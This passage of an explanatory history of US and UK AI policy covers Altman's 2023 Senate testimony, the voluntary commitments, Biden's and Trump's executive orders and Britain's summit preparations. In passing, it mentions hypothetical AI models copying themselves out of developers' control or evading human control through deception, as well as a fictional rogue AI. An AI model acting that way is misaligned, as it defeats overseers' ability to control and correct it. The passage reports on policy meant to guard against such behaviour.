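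The examples shown at the dinner were curated. Bills to name post offices suited ChatGPT well because they follow a formula and a mistake in one would hardly matter. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called the dinner a "magic show" put on for regulators by the head of a company they might regulate. Her objection is a good one, though anyone at the dinner could later try ChatGPT for themselves, as some senators already had.

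In addition to Altman's lessons, two MIT professors, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, gave House members a briefing that those present described as an "AI 101 course", according to Semafor.

### The hearing of 16 May

The morning after the dinner, Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had long criticised the AI industry's claims.

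The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, began by playing a recording of what sounded like his voice warning about disinformation and the abuse of personal data. He then explained that software trained on his Senate speeches had cloned his voice, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

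Blumenthal staged his recording because he wanted people to see a danger and agree on controls. It was the nearest thing in Congress that year to the demonstration the Franck committee had in mind. But the danger it showed was impersonation, and nobody could have inferred from it that AI might one day become hard to control.

A misunderstanding a few minutes later shows how wide that gap was. Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. When pressed, Altman said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world in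 many ways, but he didn't describe any of them.

#### What brought the senators there

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". He asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, reminded viewers that AI was not new and already corrected the spelling on their phones. He thought the new tools felt tangible because people could use them directly and see what they produced.

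Regret about social media came up even more often. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on social media, and members of both parties brought up its effects on children and Congress's failure to act. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies coming before senators to plead for regulation. ChatGPT seems to have put AI on the agenda, and regret about social media seems to have given senators a reason to act quickly.

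Several senators described experiments that they or their staff had run. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate it and received four arguments for and four against. She had also asked for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks, which led her to press Altman on whether musicians would be paid when their work was used for training. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said her staff had generated a speech about abortion rights in her style, and joked that it was good enough to make her wonder why she needed them.

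Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, reported that her office had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling station in a church in Bloomington, Minnesota. The tweet directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address ChatGPT had made up. A single question had exposed a fault that a prepared demonstration would probably have avoided.

The experiments gave senators specific worries about elections, copyright and their own speeches, but did not show them the more extreme risks, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control or helps someone make a new biological weapon. Senators depended on witnesses to learn about those risks, and heard about them from Altman.

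#### What the witnesses proposed

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses for two or three specific rules in plain English. Their answers and the rest of their testimony amounted to three different approaches.

| Witness | Main proposals | Who would enforce them | What they would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Licences for the most capable models; tests for dangerous abilities; independent audits | A new agency that could revoke licences | Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects, for the most part |
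| Montgomery | Strict rules for high-risk uses; disclosure of training data and performance; impact assessments | Existing regulators, with more resources | The underlying technology |
| Marcus | A safety review before wide release; monitoring and recalls afterwards; funding for safety research | A cabinet-level body, and preferably an international one too | Research and small releases |

Altman and Montgomery disagreed about what the government should regulate. Altman wanted powerful models to require a licence regardless of their intended use. He said it would be easiest to choose which models to cover by the computing power used to train them, but he preferred to choose by their capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create biological agents. He was thinking of future systems, and told Hirono that existing models did not need a licensing agency.

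Montgomery wanted rules to apply where AI affects people, for instance when a company uses it to screen job applicants. Hirono said it was hard to sort a general-purpose model by use, because the same chatbot can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence, and could not understand how IBM could oppose a new agency. Later, under gentler questioning from Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, Montgomery agreed that she could imagine a need for one.

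Marcus modeled his proposal on drug regulation. A company would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it to, say, 100 million people. This rule would have applied to ChatGPT, but Altman's would not have.

Hawley doubted that any agency would work, because industries tend to capture the agencies that oversee them. He proposed letting people who had been harmed sue AI companies in federal court. Marcus replied that litigation could take a decade or more and that existing law had too many gaps. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency if it lacked enough scientific expertise.

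The witnesses and senators also discussed a March open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, mainly to draw attention to the problem. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length, though he said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. Blumenthal said that America's adversaries were moving ahead, and Booker said that "nobody's pausing". The Franck committee had feared this kind of reasoning, in which each side keeps going because it expects the others to.

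Altman also defended iterative deployment, saying that it gave "you all" time to work out what rules the technology needed. He had made the same argument in his February essay, and several of the legislators he was now addressing had clearly been using the time that way.

### Schumer's framework and the Insight Forums

On 21 June the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, set out a plan for AI legislation in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He called it the SAFE Innovation Framework, in which SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. By protecting the country's foundations he meant above all protecting democracy and elections. He said innovation had to be the "North Star".

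Schumer's speech, transcribed by CSIS (2023), contained more questions than proposed rules. He asked how much the government should intervene and how to balance competition with collaboration. His firmest demand was that companies explain, in terms any user could understand, why a system had given a particular answer, though he admitted that even experts often couldn't do this.

Schumer thought ordinary hearings, in which each member asks questions for five minutes, would be too slow. He promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" that would do years of work in months. He named Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, to lead the effort with him, and warned that success was not guaranteed.

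The first forum met in private on 13 September. Fortune (2023) reported nine sessions and 165 guests by December, from technology companies, universities, investors, trade unions, government agencies and civil society groups. Committees continued to hold public hearings during this period. A hearing in July was already the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023).

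The forums gave senators more time with experts than any hearing could. But Schumer and his colleagues chose the guests and topics, and the public could not hear how company heads answered difficult questions. In May, by contrast, the public could watch Klobuchar confront Altman with the invented address.

### Who set the agenda

Critics thought the companies had too much say in the debate. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times about Altman. She argued that licensing and testing requirements could favour established companies such as his, which can afford to comply. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thought his proposals left out important matters, including limits on AI in policing and on the use of biometric data. She also noted that he showed no sign of slowing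 ChatGPT's development.

The first forum drew the same complaint. Ryan-Mosely noted in MIT Technology Review that the guest list heavily favoured technology executives. It included Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the heads of Google and Nvidia. Hawley refused to attend, objecting that senators were taking private advice from the companies they ought to regulate.

In reply, the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* pointed to the other participants, including Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. It also disputed Schumer's claim that Congress was starting from scratch, since agencies and legislators had been working on AI for some time.

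Outside critics spoke at the public hearings too. Merve Hickok, an AI ethicist, testified at the hearing where Mace opened with ChatGPT's words. She advised Congress to hear also from people misidentified by facial recognition or denied credit and jobs by biased algorithms (CAIDP, *Advances in AI*, 2023). In July, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio appeared with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023). In September, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog appeared with executives from Microsoft and Nvidia (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

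Congress heard from critics, but they did not get the same access as Altman. Marcus spoke for a few minutes at a time in a hearing. Altman did too, but he also had dinner with 60 House members the night before, briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee that afternoon, and had dinner with more than a dozen senators that evening. His manner also helped. Kennedy half-seriously asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency, and Altman said he loved his current job.

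Senators raised elections, children's safety, copyright and local newspapers on their own initiative, so the companies did not control the whole discussion. The companies probably had the most influence on discussion of the most capable future models, because senators had no experience with such models to compare with what Altman told them.

### What became law

In May 2023 Semafor reported that experts and congressional staff thought a law regulating AI could pass within six months to a year. By December 2026 Congress had still not passed a general AI law, created an AI agency or required a licence for any model.

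| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An independent body to license advanced models (Blumenthal and Hawley) | Never became law |
| No immunity for generative AI under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked a quick vote in December 2023; the bill lapsed |
| A commission to recommend AI rules (Lieu) | Lapsed in January 2025 |
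| Labels on political advertisements made with AI (Klobuchar) | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Shared computing power and data for researchers (Heinrich and Rounds) | Lapsed in January 2025, though a pilot had begun without it |
| A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons by itself (Lieu) | A weaker statement of policy became law in December 2024 |
| AI measures for the armed forces | Became law in December 2023 |

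The two proposals that succeeded both passed as part of the annual defence bill. Ambrose (2023) had noted in August that senators were attaching AI proposals to the bill and that many would probably survive. The act for 2024 included rewards for finding flaws in AI models and a prize competition for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content. Both were instructions to the Pentagon and imposed no general duties on companies such as OpenAI.

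Congress eventually passed a law that bound private companies, but in response to a different problem. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the law. Their cases fit Thomas Birkland's narrow definition of a focusing event much better than ChatGPT's launch does, because legislators could see who had been hurt and how.

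Disagreement over how to regulate AI helped hold back the broader bills. Almost everybody at the 16 May hearing wanted regulation, but they differed on whether to use licences, rules for particular uses, or lawsuits. Senators had not settled these disagreements when the forums ended. Blumenthal also remarked on the day of the hearing that industries often favour rules in general but oppose every specific rule.

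The forums also took time. Schumer and his three colleagues, as the Senate AI Working Group, published the resulting policy roadmap in May 2024, a year after the hearing and less than six months before an election. It recommended large increases in research spending and left most of the rule-making to the committees. In the House, Republicans had removed their own speaker in October 2023 and replaced him with Mike Johnson, who had co-hosted the dinner with Altman. As speaker, Johnson had more influence than almost anyone over which bills got a vote, but no general AI law followed.

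After the November 2024 election, Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and the debate shifted towards competition with China. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a friendly hearing on how to win that competition, and warned against letting ill-considered regulation slow America down (Fortune, 2025). Two years earlier he had asked for a licensing agency. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but his emphasis had changed considerably. Critics in 2023 had worried that the industry would write the rules, but the companies ended up with few federal rules to comply with.

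Opponents of regulation didn't get everything they wanted either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for years, so states kept passing their own laws while Congress passed very little.

The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the chances of a federal AI law. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judges strong legislation much more likely than before, although AI seems to have decided few races. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

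## The White House in 2023: from a laptop demonstration to an executive order

In 2023, President Joe Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show him ChatGPT. Seven months later, on 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI that ran to about 20,000 words. He could instruct federal agencies on his own authority, while Congress needed a majority in both houses to pass anything binding on AI.

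### The session in the Oval Office

Prabhakar directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and had earlier run NIST and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She described the session to Steven Levy of Wired in a May 2024 interview.

Prabhakar and her colleagues wanted a subject that would interest the president. Biden had just given the singer Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts. At the ceremony, he had joked that Springsteen came from New Jersey, across the river from Biden's own state of Delaware, and had mentioned a lawsuit between the two states. Prabhakar had never heard of the case. The group asked ChatGPT to explain it to a first grader, and the answer began with "OK, kiddo". Next they asked for a legal brief for the Supreme Court, which ChatGPT wrote in very formal language, and then for a song about the case in Springsteen's style. They also had an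 image generator make a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's desk.

According to Prabhakar, Biden said, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." She told Levy that he had known about AI before but now had direct experience of it. The session also gave her a chance to explain that the apparent magic came from computer systems that people train on data to make statistical predictions. In TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), she recalled that he then asked how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing, and what the implications and risks were.

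Biden may not have typed anything himself, since Prabhakar said "we" throughout. But White House officials said in early May that he had tried ChatGPT, and one told Reuters, in a story ThePrint carried, that he had been "extensively briefed" on it and had experimented with it. His staff arranged the demonstration and picked the tool and the tasks, but the answers came live and concerned a lawsuit that Biden knew better than his adviser did, so he could judge some of what he saw for himself.

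The tasks still favored ChatGPT, because a children's explanation, a legal brief and a song all show off fluent writing, and a president glancing at a brief is unlikely to check its citations. Senator Klobuchar's staff learned more about ChatGPT's faults by asking it about a polling station. But Prabhakar worked for Biden and had no product to sell, so her demonstration is not open to the objection raised against Sam Altman's dinner at the Capitol, that a company was performing for its possible regulators.

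TIME suggests that the executive order might not have happened without the session. Prabhakar made a more modest claim, that the main thing that changed in that period was Biden's sense of urgency. She was describing her own success a year later, but even by her account, Biden sped up work that others had begun. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. On 16 February 2023, about a month before the session, Biden had signed an order on racial equity that, as he later described it, told his cabinet to root out bias in the design and use of AI.

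### The meetings of April, May and June

Biden met his science advisory council on 4 April, within about two weeks of the session. He said that AI could help with disease and climate change but might also endanger society, the economy and national security (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*). A reporter asked whether he thought AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he replied. "It could be."

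Biden, like many senators, wanted to act early because of social media. He said it had already shown the harm that powerful technologies can do without safeguards, especially to young people. He also said that companies should make sure their products are safe before releasing them, and he or his officials repeated this at nearly every later step.

The council then briefed him in private. Ambrose (2023), in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, reported that Prabhakar had announced two projects in a speech the week before: a centre to build on NIST's risk framework and a plan to give researchers shared computing power and data. Both grew out of work that predated ChatGPT's release. Prabhakar argued that wealthy companies were driving the most advanced research, and that the country also needed AI that served the public.

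On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris hosted the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House. Biden dropped in and told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger." He also said he hoped they could "educate us" on what society most needed. The White House summary (2023) lists three main topics: openness about AI systems, ways of checking that they are safe and effective, and protecting them from attackers.

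Euronews' *Joe Biden and Kamala Harris meet with Big Tech CEOs* (2023) reports that the administration announced that day that it would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes and issue guidance on how federal agencies could use AI. It also announced that several companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to let hackers test their models in public at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas in August. This was the closest the White House came to arranging hands-on experience for outsiders. Heather Frase, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the event would let skilled and creative people probe the systems in one big burst, though probably less thoroughly than a long audit would.

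Biden heard from a different group on 20 June, at a hotel in San Francisco. *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future* (Boak, 2023) reported that he was to meet eight experts from universities and advocacy groups. They included the social media critic Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2023), he said he had "a lot to learn", then asked the press to leave.

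The critics got their own meeting, which Congress had not given many of them. But Biden was in the area to raise money for his re-election campaign, and Microsoft's chief technology officer had hosted one of his fundraisers the day before. By then senior officials were meeting two or three times a week about AI, and they wanted AI companies to make promises.

### The voluntary commitments

They got those promises on 21 July. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) names the seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each accepted the same eight commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023):

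1. Test models before major releases by "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, with some testers from outside the company.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
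5. Help people tell when AI has generated a sound or an image, for example with a watermark.
6. Publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do.
7. Carry out research on bias, privacy and other risks to society.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Under the first commitment, testers were to check whether a model could copy itself, control physical equipment, find and exploit software flaws, or make biological or chemical weapons easier to build.

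ChatGPT had made AI urgent for the White House, but the safeguards that followed were mostly for its successors. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than anything then on the market, and the text gave GPT-4 as an example of the existing standard. The promise to label AI output covered only sound and images, so companies could leave a chatbot's prose unmarked.

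This was a reasonable way to use a demonstration. The models already on sale were, as far as anyone knew, not very dangerous, and rules for the next generation could take effect before its release. It also suited the companies, which didn't have to change anything they were already selling. The text set no penalties and let the companies decide how to carry out most of the commitments. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

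### What impressed and alarmed Biden

Just before Biden signed the executive order, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and bad poetry written by AI. He had also encountered voice cloning, which Reed called "incredible and terrifying" because it could turn three seconds of someone's voice into an entire fake conversation.

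The dog matches Prabhakar's account of the Oval Office session, and the bad poetry may have been the Springsteen song. She does not mention voice cloning, which seems to have frightened Biden more. Boak and O'Brien report that he made labelling AI content a priority because of the possibility of false images and sounds. He also worried that fraudsters could take money from older people by imitating a relative's voice over the phone.

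This is the clearest link between something Biden saw and something he ordered, but it has little to do with ChatGPT, which handled only text at launch. The danger of a cloned voice is obvious within seconds, as it was with Senator Blumenthal's recording in May, whereas a chatbot's cheerful explanation of a lawsuit doesn't make its dangers obvious so quickly.

Biden also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

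The film cannot have started the policy, despite the attention it got in news coverage. It opened on 12 July, only nine days before the companies made their commitments, and Fortune (2023) noted that the order had been months in the making and that Biden was already alarmed before he saw the film. The film is also fiction, so it gives no evidence of what AI can do. At most, it showed him an AI escaping human control, which neither ChatGPT nor a cloned voice could have done.

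Some of what Biden saw was meant to encourage him. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked to him about using AI to explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme floods now that climate change had made past records less reliable. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled being told that the government could not move at its normal pace. Biden's meeting with aides to finish the order was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that included a mass shooting in Maine and the start of a new House speaker's term.

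### Executive Order 14110

An executive order directs the federal government. It cannot create a licensing agency or a new crime, and it can bind private companies only where Congress has given the president that power. Biden based the strongest part of his order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents intervene in industry for national defence.

The executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (learned numerical values) that posed, or could easily be modified to pose, a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear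 weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Developers had to tell the government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they were protecting it from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model weights, and how they were guarding them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done about any problems

Officials needed a simple way to decide who had to report, so the order set provisional thresholds based on computing power. A model exceeded the threshold if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data centre, had very fast connections, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster running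 at full capacity would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

These figures again put ChatGPT outside the rules. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, and the first ChatGPT ran on a smaller model. Computing power is easy to measure before training ends, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

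The order required companies only to report, even for the models it covered. It gave no official the power to stop a release, however badly a model had done in testing. Biden's repeated demand that companies make products safe before releasing them therefore never became a legal duty, and OpenAI could continue with iterative deployment.

#### NIST and the safety institute

NIST received much of the technical work, most of it due within 270 days. It had to write a supplement on generative AI to its risk framework, advise developers on writing secure software, and begin work on ways to measure dangerous abilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, which companies would use for the tests they reported to the government.

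The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST separately from the order, though the order is often credited with creating it. Harris announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order. The institute took on much of the testing work, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release.

#### New measures and older ones

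Much of the executive order continued earlier programmes, some from Donald Trump's first term, so it was not entirely a response to ChatGPT.

| Part of the order | What it did | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on powerful models and clusters | Made developers and owners inform the government | New, and aimed at models beyond ChatGPT |
| Labelling of AI content | Told Commerce to study methods and write guidance | New to the White House's plans in 2023; a response to generative AI |
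| Generative AI in federal offices | Discouraged blanket bans and encouraged secure access for low-risk work | A direct response to tools like ChatGPT |
| NIST's supplement on generative AI | Extended the existing risk framework | Earlier work, adapted |
| Checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies | Told Commerce to propose rules on reporting large training runs | Built on a Trump order of January 2021 |
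| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Required a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards | The Blueprint, NIST's framework and a Trump order of December 2020 |

The section on federal offices came closest to naming ChatGPT. It told officials to speed up security approval for generative AI products, beginning with chat interfaces based on large language models, programming assistants and image generators. It also called for staff to have access to them, at least for experiments and routine tasks. Like the House's trial of ChatGPT Plus, the section treated the chatbot mainly as useful office software.

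The order's breadth was also partly due to people who had worried about AI for years. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to address harms AI was already causing. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, one of the groups that met officials, wanted the government to hold the technology industry accountable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, told Boak and O'Brien that police use of AI was among the hardest questions. Neither concern depended on ChatGPT, but its fame meant that both groups had the president's attention.

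Prabhakar told Levy that agencies had met all the order's 90-day deadlines, including the one for imposing the reporting duty. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

### Revocation, and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, and to suspend or undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The duty to report on powerful models ended with the order, because Congress had passed nothing to replace it.

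Trump's decision did not undo the work that agencies had completed. Companies could still use the supplement on generative AI that NIST had published in July 2024. In April 2025 the administration replaced Biden's rules for federal agencies with its own, but kept the chief AI officers and some minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. That June it renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models by agreement with their developers.

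The companies' July 2023 commitments never depended on the order. They arguably remain in effect because no federal regulation has replaced them, though nobody can enforce them.

The new administration presented AI mainly as a race. The government's web page for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. It lists orders on AI for science and on a single national policy. The national policy order, issued in December 2025, set out to challenge state AI laws after the Senate had refused to block them.

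### Federal policy in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that restored part of what he had revoked. Cameron (2026) describes it as a sharp change of course in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still criticizes the constraints the previous administration placed on developers, but acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns.

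Under it, the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, secretly tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and uses the results to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to select those partners. The aim is to let hospitals, banks and other operators of important systems fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same models.

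| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | Voluntary cooperation |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Those with advanced cyber abilities, as judged by secret tests |
| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government receives | Information about the model and its test results | Access to the model itself |

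Trump's order is weaker in most respects, and it expressly bars reading its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing, which Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. But officials with access to a model can run their own tests, whereas under Biden's reporting duty they relied on the results of tests that companies chose to run. A threshold based on a model's abilities is also closer to what Altman said he preferred. If a developer declines to take part, however, the government gets less information than it did in 2023.

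On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a further order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the White House unveiled an accord with the industry. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Biden's White House also began with voluntary promises, in July 2023, but described them as a step towards binding rules.

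## Britain and the Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak saw OpenAI's chatbot technology months before President Biden did, and shortly before he became Britain's prime minister in October 2022. According to *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025), Reid Hoffman, an American investor then on OpenAI's board, showed the program that summer to Matt Clifford, a British venture capitalist who had just become chair of a government research agency. Clifford asked it for a dialogue between God and the pope about what AI would mean for the Catholic Church, and was astounded when it immediately produced a coherent script. (Clarke calls the program ChatGPT, though OpenAI had not yet chosen that name.) When Clifford learned that Hoffman had not shown it to any governments, he arranged for Sunak to meet Sam Altman.

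The early demonstration impressed Sunak, but several people told Clarke that he did not immediately understand its implications and that the worldwide reaction to ChatGPT caught him off guard. He seems to have learned more from the public's response than from his private showing and access to the head of the company. In *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview with Elliott (2026), he still used ChatGPT's rapid uptake to make his case, contrasting it with that of electricity, which he said took about 70 years to reach 100 million users.

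### From growth to safety

On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Sunak's government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper setting out its planned policy. Ministers wrote that they wanted Britain to become an "AI superpower" and did not intend to introduce new legislation at first. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, to uses of AI in their own fields. Ministers conceded that no single regulator was likely to be responsible for large language models, but thought it "premature" to take specific action on them. They gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger that officials should monitor. They also suggested that developers might be required to report models above a certain size, a requirement Biden ordered in the United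 States seven months later.

The next step was mainly about economic growth too. On 24 April Sunak announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of the technology Britain needed to master. Ministers promised higher productivity, better public services and "sovereign" national capabilities. They often mentioned safety, but largely as a way to win businesses' and the public's trust so that they would use AI. At this point ChatGPT had made the British government want to catch up, much as it had Google.

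Sunak's emphasis changed in May. On the 24th he met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they talked politely about the British economy until Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks. He asked why they had signed a statement that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement was not published until 30 May, so either Sunak had seen it early or TIME's two sources had combined separate conversations. In either case, he was worried by a warning from people who built the technology.

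Accounts also differ on who suggested a summit. TIME reports that Sunak invited the three men to a summit that Britain was already planning. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, write that the company heads argued that month that Britain could lead one. A House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI in 2018, before ChatGPT's release.

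Sunak announced the summit in June. Policymakers were then "in a state of panic" after the extinction statement, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers, including "the most extreme risks of all". He put the taskforce, which kept its original £100 million, under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the March letter calling for a pause. The UK government said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research".

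Clifford, whom Sunak appointed as one of his two representatives for the summit, explained the reasoning to MPs a week after it ended. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he began with ChatGPT and GPT-4 but based his argument on the models that would follow. He called the summer of 2023 "the calm before the storm" and expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, which had reportedly cost about $60 million. He said that more spending had reliably produced more capable models, but that not even the developers could predict which new abilities would appear, and that almost anyone would be able to use them.

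This was an extrapolation, and trying ChatGPT could provide only the starting point. The rest came from the developers' warnings and from knowing how much they planned to spend. Sunak had other motives. Ritchie and colleagues describe a government looking for economic growth and a global role after Brexit. Clifford told ChinaTalk that Sunak saw a limited time to act and thought Britain was small and nimble enough to do so.

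By October Sunak was himself warning about the dangers of AI. On the 19th, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he wanted other governments to acknowledge that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". A week later his officials published papers on the risks of frontier AI. The officials thought that until 2025 generative AI was more likely to worsen existing threats, such as fraud and cyberattacks, than to create new ones. Looking further ahead, they found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable systems that people failed to control. In its response on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government credited this research with laying the groundwork for an international agreement on assessing the science.

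In a speech at the Royal Society that week, Sunak said that only the developers were testing the most advanced models, and that nobody should rely on developers "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The government had kept the white paper's policy on legislation, even though Sunak now described the danger very differently.

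### The guests, and China

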